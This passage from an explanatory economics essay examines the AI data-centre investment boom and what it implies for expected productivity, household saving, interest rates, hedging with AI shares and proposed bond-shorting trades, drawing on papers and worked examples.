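Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) say in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a Federal Reserve note, that company figures can also be too low because they may miss data centres that the companies rent. Forecasts are even less certain. At the end of 2025, Brandsaas, García and colleagues (2025) projected in *Estimating Aggregate Data Center Investment with Project-level Data* that American data centre investment in 2027 would be between $360 billion and $930 billion, depending on how many new projects companies announced.

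### What growth would justify the spending

Wachter and Wachter infer from this spending what the companies believe about AI. They assume that companies keep building until the last dollar of equipment earns just enough to cover its replacement and pay investors. More productive AI makes more equipment worth having, and in their model, productivity and the amount of equipment rise in proportion. They can therefore use the growth in the companies' capital to infer how much more productive the companies think AI has become.

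Before the boom, the five companies invested $155 billion a year. If their equipment loses a quarter of its value each year, that is enough to maintain a stock worth $620 billion. From 2024 to 2027 they will have invested about $2,452 billion, of which $1,090 billion is Wachter and Wachter's own estimate for 2027. Some of this replaces old equipment and the rest enlarges the stock. Suppose the stock becomes X times as large in the first year, and the companies then maintain it for three more years. In billions of dollars,

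total investment = 620 × [(X − 1) + 0.25 + 3 × 0.25 × X]

Setting the total to 2,452 gives an X of about 2.7, so the companies must believe that AI is 2.7 times as productive as before. Leaving out 2027 lowers X to about 2.0, and assuming that equipment lasts six years, as Alphabet does for its servers, lowers it to about 2.3.

Because AI made up only about 3% of the economy beforehand, a 2.7-fold jump would on its own make GDP about 5% larger by 2030 than it would otherwise have been. That is less than 1 percentage point a year of extra growth, but it is enough to justify the spending.

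Wachter and Wachter get much larger effects by allowing for further jumps of the same size. They assume a 50% chance of one in 2029 and another 50% chance in 2030.

| | No further jump | One further jump | Two further jumps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Extra GDP by 2030 | 5% | 20% | 58% |
| AI's share of the economy | 8% | 19% | 39% |

Wachter and Wachter chose the 50% probability because it represents the greatest possible uncertainty about whether a jump will happen, and because industry forecasts differ widely. They didn't derive it from the investment data, so the companies' spending is evidence for the first column, while the other two show what would follow if AI kept surprising people. Even in the last column, extra growth is less than 7% a year, compared with the 30% growth in Maresca's 2025 model.

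They infer from share prices that the chance of another jump after 2030 is 4% a year. In May 2026, large American companies paid annual dividends of about 1% of their share price. If investors require a return of 8%, dividends have to grow by about 7% a year for ever to justify that price. This probably overstates investors' expected growth in total profits, because companies also buy back their own shares, which raises the dividend on each remaining share. With a 4% annual chance of another jump, AI's expected addition to GDP by 2050 is 30% in the first column, with a one-in-ten chance that AI adds 58% or more.

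### Why companies might be building so much

The simplest explanation for the boom is that companies expect ordinary profits. Carollo and colleagues attribute the surge in investment to current and expected demand for AI services, and the companies' latest results support this. Chittum (2026) reports in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* that revenue at Microsoft's cloud business grew by 48% over the year and Google's more than doubled. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said demand still exceeded supply.

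Under Wachter and Wachter's assumptions, each dollar of AI capital must earn 40 cents a year, 15 for investors and 25 to replace worn-out equipment. This year's investment of about $730 billion would therefore have to bring in roughly $290 billion a year after running costs. Managers may be overestimating these earnings, as they did when they laid too much fibre-optic cable in the late 1990s. In Caballero's model, such optimism can still leave the economy richer if it lasts long enough.

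Companies might also build because they fear being left behind. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) calls the large cloud companies' investment partly defensive, since a company that doesn't invest may lose its business customers to one that does. This fear can lead companies to build too many data centres even if nobody is wrong about the technology. If five companies each build enough to serve 40% of the market, together they will have twice the capacity customers want. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, acknowledged that spreading the investment over 25 years might be more convenient, but said "that's not the world that we live in".

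Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that a race would make their method overstate AI's productivity. They repeat the calculation for each company separately and still find large jumps, ranging from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle. These jumps could still reflect a race, because a company that expected to double its share of the market would want twice as much capital even if AI became no more productive.

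Or investors might want a claim on the income that workers will lose. They would then accept poor returns for years, as the households in Maresca's model do, and companies could raise money for data centres very cheaply. But the stock market's reaction to the October results suggests that investors still care a good deal about profits in the next few years. Alphabet's shares fell by almost 13% in a day after its profits and revenue missed forecasts, partly because its search business had slowed, even though it was building more data centres than ever. Amazon's shares fell by about 7% after it also missed forecasts, while Microsoft's rose after it beat them.

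Fitzgerald counted how often executives mentioned superintelligence when presenting their companies' financial results, and found no mentions at Amazon or Alphabet. This is weak evidence about their motives, since few executives would want to tell the public that they expect income now paid as wages to go to their companies instead.

A race between companies is different from the contest between households in Maresca's model. Amazon and Microsoft can compete for customers without households changing how much they spend or save.

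### What households are saving

If companies are investing for ordinary profits or out of fear of one another, households have no special reason to save more, and those who expect to share in the growth may save less. But if households are competing to own future AI, their saving should rise sharply. In the earlier example based on Maresca's model, with λ = 1, after setting aside enough to replace worn-out capital, a household goes from saving about 15% of its income to about 75%.

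Americans saved 4.1% of their after-tax income in October 2026, according to the BEA's *Personal Income and Outlays, October 2026* (2026). A year earlier they saved about 5%, an economist told Marketplace in *The economy grew 3.4% this summer* (2026). The St. Louis Fed's *Personal Saving Rate* (2026) shows the rate falling from 4.5% in July to 3.8% in September. It rose a little in October because incomes jumped, while inflation-adjusted spending hardly changed.

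The model's prediction is therefore far off. The low saving rate also makes it hard to believe that large amounts of competitive and precautionary saving are pushing interest rates in opposite directions, because there is no sign of either kind of saving.

Some people may want to save for AI but be unable to, since prices have been rising quickly and many households are short of money. A small group who expect transformative AI could also be saving much more without a visible change in the national saving rate. If people who receive 1% of all income raised their saving rate from 5% to 80%, the national rate would rise by only 0.75 percentage points, which weaker saving by everyone else could easily offset. But a group that small would also have little effect on interest rates unless it owned a great deal of wealth.

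Another possibility is that companies are saving on their shareholders' behalf. A company can't pay out the money it spends on data centres, and official figures for household saving don't count this money. Over the past year, the four companies that invested the most had $62 billion left after their investment, down from $209 billion the year before. But this $147 billion drop is only about half a percent of GDP.

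Total investment is a broader check, because extra saving by households or companies should raise it, as it does in Maresca's model. Alisdair McKay, an economist at the Minneapolis Fed, told Horwich that US private investment has stayed roughly flat as a share of GDP since 2018. McKay said that one would expect such a great opportunity to increase investment, "but we have not done that in the aggregate." So far, investment in data centres has mostly replaced other kinds of investment.

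### How the boom raises rates without belief in transformative AI

Companies that borrow to build data centres push up interest rates regardless of what people believe about AI's future. McKay points out that the five largest companies' investment could soon equal about 20% of all private investment in the United States, though some of that investment will be abroad.

The boom also changes the kind of debt that investors have to hold. *How AI Debt Financing Impacts Duration Supply and Interest Rates* (De Vere, Ramaswamy and Searls, 2026), a Dallas Fed study, examines the supply of duration, meaning the amount of debt whose price falls sharply when rates rise. If AI companies sell more thirty-year bonds, investors have to take on more of this risk and will want a higher yield.

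De Vere and colleagues also describe two less direct ways this can happen. First, private lenders often charge a rate that moves with the market, and a borrower who prefers a fixed rate can arrange a swap, in which someone else accepts fixed payments in exchange for changing ones. The other party then bears much the same risk as the owner of a long bond. Second, AI companies' bonds may crowd out bank bonds. Banks commonly use swaps to take back the interest rate risk on the bonds they sell, so investors as a whole end up with more of that risk if AI companies' bonds replace bank bonds.

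Long-term borrowing by AI companies raises the reward for lending long-term but has little direct effect on the short-term rates that investors expect. Lawler found that much of this year's rise in ten-year yields came from higher expected short-term rates, so this borrowing probably isn't the main cause.

Shareholders who have grown richer on AI also spend more. Jonathan Pingle, an economist at UBS, told Marketplace that stock market gains from AI were helping to support consumers. If shareholders spent 3 cents of each extra dollar, a $10 trillion rise in the value of their shares would lower the national saving rate by about 1.2 percentage points, slightly more than it fell over the past year. People who spend more have less to lend, which pushes interest rates up. Maresca's model also predicts higher rates, but as a result of the opposite behaviour.

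AI companies' purchases have also driven up the price of memory chips and other equipment. Carollo and colleagues find that these increases have raised overall inflation. If investors expect the Federal Reserve to respond by raising short-term rates, real yields rise too.

Weaker housing investment offsets some of the AI boom's upward pressure on interest rates. Housing investment is weaker partly because high rates discourage building, and partly because data centres make construction more expensive by competing for the same materials and labour. If rates fell and builders returned, total investment would jump and push rates back up.

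In the Euler equation, interest rates depend on how fast consumption grows, so a boom in data centres should raise them less than an equally large boom in consumer goods and services. Cristina Arellano, another economist at the Minneapolis Fed, told Horwich that technology makes up about 15% of American output but only 7% of consumption.

A falling labour share could hold rates down too. Dario Perkins, an economist at the research firm TS Lombard, observes that estimates of the neutral rate have tended to fall along with workers' share of income. According to a Reuters column, he concludes that predictions of permanently higher bond yields are probably wrong unless this share recovers. His view is close to that of Maresca's 2026 paper and the opposite of that in the 2025 paper.

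### How much a rise in yields can prove

Because many ordinary causes raise yields, a rise in yields is very weak evidence that households are competing to own AI. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that Maresca's 2025 model describes what is happening now. They think yields are certain to rise if it does, and 80% likely to rise if it doesn't, because of deficits, inflation and data centres. Seeing yields rise should increase their confidence in the model only from 10% to about 12%.

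The fall in the saving rate should move them much further in the other direction. If they think saving had a 5% chance of falling under the competition model and a 50% chance otherwise, their confidence in the model should drop from 12% to a little over 1%. Those probabilities are a matter of judgement, but the fall in saving is hard to reconcile with the model under any reasonable choice. Yields also tend to fall around releases of new AI models, which doesn't support the competition model either.

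A milder kind of competition could be affecting share prices instead. The saving rate can't rule this out, because when someone buys an existing share, the seller may spend the money. But this version of the theory predicts little change in bond yields, so their rise doesn't support it. It predicts that investors will accept unusually low returns on AI shares to secure a claim on future income, whereas in Wachter and Wachter's model they demand higher returns because AI is risky. Nobody can directly observe the returns investors expect, and a high share price is consistent with either a low required return or fast growth in profits.

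Rising yields would be much stronger evidence for the 2025 model if households were also cutting their spending to buy capital. Short-term yields would be especially informative, because the model predicts that they will jump well before AI arrives, while long-term borrowing for data centres mainly affects long-term yields.

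## What an investor would do under each view

The couple might want to own AI shares even if they expected to lose money on average, because the shares could pay off just when their wages stop. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI takes their jobs next year and halves their spending. An AI fund that costs $100 today will be worth $96 if they keep their jobs and $130 if they lose them. The average is $99.40, a small loss. But at η = 1, an extra dollar is worth twice as much to them once their spending has halved. With those dollars counted double, the fund is worth 0.9 × 96 + 0.1 × 2 × 130 = 112.4, while $100 in cash is worth 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 2 × 100 = 110.

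Hedging means buying something because it gains value when the rest of your finances go wrong. People buy house insurance for this reason, even though most pay in more than they get back. AI shares are a hedge only for people whose income AI threatens. Fortune (2026) points out that a young employee of a major AI company may have a salary, a career and a large shareholding that all depend on the same boom. Buying more AI shares would add to that employee's risk.

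### Paying extra for AI shares as insurance

*Hedging the Singularity* works out how this motive would affect share prices. AI agents wrote nearly all of the paper. Andrew Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, gave them a short outline and a set of 25 tests, chose the best of five drafts and corrected a few errors. Chen wrote the preface and most of an appendix about the process. In the preface, Chen warns that the paper's result about households blocking AI development is wrong as stated.

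In the model, there is a small chance each year of a "singularity", a sudden jump in what AI can do. It raises the economy's total consumption by 50% but halves the typical household's share, so the household spends 25% less. The gains go to people who own private AI companies, in which households can't invest. Households can buy listed AI shares, which pay 15% of all dividends before the first singularity and 32% after it. Their dividends therefore rise to 3.2 times their old level, while other companies' dividends rise to only 1.2 times theirs.

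With risk aversion of 4, an extra dollar is more than three times as valuable to a household that has lost a quarter of its spending. Households therefore bid up the price of AI shares. The table shows prices as a multiple of yearly dividends.

| Yearly chance of a singularity | Other shares | AI shares | AI shares, if one singularity in five kills everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.8 | 10.4 | 10.2 |
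| 0.5% | 11.1 | 15.5 | 13.8 |
| 1.0% | 13.3 | 26.5 | 20.5 |

With a 1% yearly chance, investors pay twice as much for a dollar of AI dividends as for a dollar of other dividends. The risk of extinction lowers the price because AI dividends are worthless as insurance if nobody survives to collect them.

The model's equations imply that, with a 1% chance of a singularity each year and no extinction risk, AI shares return 5.8% in an ordinary year and other shares 9.7%. In the year of the first singularity, AI shares return about 150% and other shares about 32%. Weighted by the probability of each kind of year, the average return is 7.3% for AI shares and 9.9% for other shares, so an investor who holds AI shares as insurance gives up about 2.6 percentage points a year.

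The comparison between the two kinds of share is more useful than the absolute figures, because the same parameters imply a safe real interest rate of about 10%, roughly three times the actual long-term rate. Large American companies' shares cost about 100 times their dividends. According to the paper, the technology-heavy NASDAQ index has risen about 50% more than the broader S&P 500 since 2015, but some of this reflects faster growth in earnings, so the gap isn't clear evidence of hedging.

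The hedge also gets worse as more people buy it. Without any chance of a singularity, AI shares would cost 9.5 times their dividends. At 26.5 times dividends, a couple gets little more than a third as many shares for the same money.

Households would need less of a hedge if they expected the government to share the gains. In a more extreme version of the model, total consumption rises tenfold but the household's share falls to a twentieth, so its spending halves. If the government then taxed the AI owners at 30% and wasted 27% of the revenue, the household would still spend 3.5 times as much as before the singularity.

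People may buy AI shares to hedge against lost wages or to compete for ownership of future AI, as in Maresca's 2025 model. A hedger wants enough shares to replace lost wages and doesn't mind if other people own just as many. A hedger will also gladly hold bonds that keep their value when wages stop, whereas someone competing for ownership demands a high yield on them.

### Four assets in three outcomes

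The couple have some savings, but their largest asset is their future pay. Thirty years of pay at $100,000 a year is worth about $1.96 million today at a 3% interest rate. The next table shows how the value of that pay, and of three investments they might make, would change in three outcomes.

In the first scenario, people compete to own AI and the thirty-year yield rises from 3% to 12.22%, as in Maresca's 2025 model with λ = 1 and Cotra's forecasts. In the second scenario, workers who fear for their wages put their savings into safe bonds, which pushes the yield to zero. In both, the couple's pay stops after ten years. AI companies' profits are 3.2 times what investors had expected, and total profits across all companies are 1.5 times what they had expected, as with dividends in Chen's model. Investors pay the same price as before for each dollar of profit.

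In the third outcome, AI disappoints. The yield stays at 3% and the couple keep their jobs. AI companies make up 15% of the stock market at the start. Their profits turn out to be half what investors had expected, and investors pay half as much for each dollar of profit.

| | Race to own AI | Rush into safe bonds | AI disappoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thirty-year yield | 12.22% | 0% | 3% |
| Thirty-year bond | −92% | +143% | 0% |
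| Broad shares | +50% | +50% | −11% |
| AI company shares | +220% | +220% | −75% |
| Future wages | −71% | −49% | 0% |

AI shares would hedge the couple's wages, since the shares gain when the couple lose their wages and fall when the couple keep them. But losing their wages would cut the value of the couple's future pay by about $960,000, while $100,000 of AI shares would gain $220,000. They would need more than $400,000 of AI shares to cover the loss, and few couples aged thirty-five have that much to invest.

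The figures for shares depend heavily on the price investors pay per dollar of profit. If faster growth or greater risk halved that price in the first two outcomes, broad shares would lose 25%, though AI shares would still gain 60%. AI companies could also make up more of the market, and if they made up 40% of it, they would bring broad shares down by 30% in the third outcome. And the companies listed today may not be the ones that earn the profits.

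Advisor Perspectives (2026), in a reply to Musk's advice not to save, describes something like the third outcome, in which the data centres don't pay off and the stock market takes years to recover. The government would collect less tax and still owe its debts and pensions, so bonds might not hold their value either. People who had followed Musk's advice would reach retirement without savings.

The economists' disagreement disrupts an investor's plans most when it comes to bonds. Someone who bets $100 against the bond gains $92 in the first outcome and loses $143 in the second. If these were the only possible outcomes, the first would need a probability above 61% for the bet to make money on average. The couple would also lose their wages in the second outcome, so the bet would lose money when they most needed it. If they held the bond instead, it would help replace their wages in the second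 outcome but lose nearly all its value in the first.

A thirty-year yield of zero is an extreme case, however, since bond yields fall only slightly in Maresca's 2026 paper. If the thirty-year yield fell by half a percentage point, the bond would gain about 16%, and someone betting against it would break even if the race outcome had only a 15% chance. Whether the bet is worth making therefore depends on how far yields could fall as well as which way they are likely to move. PIMCO takes the opposite view, calling AI potentially "bond-bullish over the medium term", but it manages bond funds and so has an interest in saying this.

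### The trades that Chow, Halperin and Mazlish proposed

In their 2023 essay, Chow and colleagues suggested two trades for people who thought that investors were underestimating AI.

The first is to sell long-term government bonds short, as a bet that real interest rates will rise. A short seller borrows a bond, sells it, and hopes to buy it back more cheaply before returning it. Ordinary investors can do this through funds that hold the short positions for them. According to the essay, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had publicly described making such a bet.

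Chow and colleagues estimate the gains using duration, which is roughly the percentage by which a bond's price falls when rates rise by one percentage point. By this measure, a fund with a duration of 20 years would lose about 60% if rates rose by 3 points. The measure overstates the loss from a large rise, so a bond with a single payment due in twenty years would actually lose about 44%. Chow and colleagues estimate that around $1 trillion is at stake in the American government bond market, and argue that professional investors are unlikely to leave so much money unclaimed. Their argument is also a reason to doubt that the trade is as good as it looks.

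The bet has made money so far, because the thirty-year real yield has risen from 1.6% at the end of 2022 to around 3% now. Over that period, an inflation-linked bond with a single payment due at the end of 2052 lost about a quarter of its real value, and a short seller would have gained that amount before costs. But much of the rise in yields probably had causes other than AI, so the gain doesn't show that the reasoning about AI was right.

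A correct bet can also fail because it is too early. Suppose someone with $100,000 sells short $100,000 of thirty-year bonds at a yield of 3%, and the yield falls to 1% before it rises to 12%. The fall to 1% raises the bonds' price by 80%, leaving the investor down $80,000. The broker will probably demand more money or close the position, and if it is closed, the investor misses the rise in yields they predicted. Chow and colleagues acknowledge this risk. Borrowing to enlarge the bet increases it.

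Explosive growth would also make a winning bet less useful. After ten years of 30% growth, a gain of $92 is worth about as much as $7 today to people who share in the growth if η = 1, or about 50 cents if η = 2. The bet is therefore most useful if other investors change their minds well before AI makes everyone rich, and it pays nothing if AI kills everyone first. The couple, however, fear that growth will leave them poor, so a gain would be worth a great deal to them, but so would the money they lost if yields fell.

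The second trade is to borrow now, at rates that look too low, and spend the money. It doesn't require other investors to later agree that rates were too low. The essay gives the example of someone who sees a 50% chance of human extinction next year and otherwise expects the same income as now. If this person borrows $10 without interest, they expect to repay $5 on average, because there is a 50% chance that nobody will be alive to repay it, so they would want to borrow at any interest rate below 100%. Chow and colleagues suggest that philanthropists who think this way could borrow to fund AI safety work.

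For most households, the closest equivalent to shorting long-term bonds is a long fixed-rate mortgage. A couple who borrow $300,000 for thirty years at 3% after inflation pay about $15,300 a year. If the thirty-year yield then rose to 12.22%, about $121,000 of bonds would cover all their remaining payments. If rates fell instead, American borrowers could usually refinance, which a short seller can't do.

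The danger is that the couple's mortgage payments will continue after their wages stop. After ten years they would still owe about $228,000, and banks would be reluctant to refinance a mortgage for two people without jobs. If they had spent the borrowed money, as the second trade requires, they would have nothing to repay it with. Borrowing this way suits people who expect either extinction or riches, but it is close to the worst plan for people who expect to be poor.

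### Whether to save more or less

Consumption smoothing favours spending now, while competition to own future AI and the fear of losing wages favour saving. A simple calculation shows how the balance depends on η and on how AI would affect a household.

In this example, a person's remaining life is split into two equal halves. In the first half, they earn wages and decide how much to save. They don't prefer spending sooner to spending later, and their savings neither grow nor shrink except where noted in the table. The table gives the percentage of first-half income they would save to get the most value from their spending.

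| What the person expects in the second half | η = 0.5 | η = 1 | η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same wages as now | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| An even chance of the same wages or none | 37% | 39% | 42% |
| No wages | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| No wages, and an even chance that savings are useless | 20% | 33% | 41% |
| No wages, but savings grow tenfold | 91% | 50% | 24% |
| AI takes over the wages, shared out by wealth, λ = 1 | 71% | 50% | 33% |
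| AI takes over the wages, shared out by wealth, λ = 2 | 84% | 62% | 41% |

In the last two rows, AI earns as much as workers did, and all households start equal and save the same amount. If wealth made no difference (λ = 0), they would save nothing.

For every value of η, an even chance of losing their wages leads someone who would otherwise save nothing to save about 40% of their income. This effect is slightly stronger at higher values of η, because the person is more afraid of being poor. The effect of competition weakens as η rises. With λ = 1, saving falls from 71% to 33%, because people who will already have an income from AI gain less from adding to it.

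The chance that extinction or abundance for everyone will make savings useless is a reason to save less. *How much money should we be saving for retirement?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests scaling retirement savings by the chance that transformative AI won't have arrived. If that chance is 50%, someone who would otherwise save 50% of their income would save 25%. The table gives 33% at η = 1 and 41% at η = 2. Simple scaling cuts saving too far in these cases because it doesn't account for how badly people will need the money if AI doesn't arrive.

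This person also has little to gain from saving less. At η = 1, cutting saving from 50% to 33% is worth about as much to them as a 6% rise in spending throughout their life. If they end up needing the savings, they will have a third less to live on. For the couple, the risk is the reverse of what the rule implies, since they will need savings most if AI arrives and takes their jobs. One reader of the post planned to buy AI shares for that reason.

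High returns could justify either more saving or less. If savings grow tenfold, a person with η = 0.5 saves 91% of their income, while one with η = 2 saves only 24%, because even that will pay for a comfortable life later. Macroeconomists usually put η above 1, so the prospect of very high returns would be a reason to spend more now.

That row also describes someone who lives on capital, if the percentages refer to their wealth instead of their wages. With η = 2, a shareholder who expects their wealth to grow tenfold would spend 76% of it in the first half of their remaining life, compared with 50% if they expected no growth. The same news about AI can therefore lead a rich shareholder to spend more and a worker to save more. But a shareholder might save more too if they expect to compete for future AI, or if they value wealth for its own sake, as the owners in Caballero's model do.

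Many workers couldn't follow a plan to save 40% of their income. Another Fortune article cites a Federal Reserve survey in which only 55% of American adults had saved enough to cover three months of expenses. Fewer than half could pay an expense of $2,000 or more from savings. In the Boston Fed's 2025 survey, 35% of workers who could afford less than they could a year earlier expected to save a smaller share of their pay, compared with 11% of those who could afford the same.

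People who wait until AI affects their pay may find it harder to save. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) models automation as lowering workers' wages and saving, which also removes one source of money for further automation. A couple earning $100,000 a year who saved 40% of it for ten years would have $400,000 before any return. If AI halved their pay after five years and they kept saving 40%, they would have $300,000, and their pay after saving would fall from $60,000 a year to $30,000.
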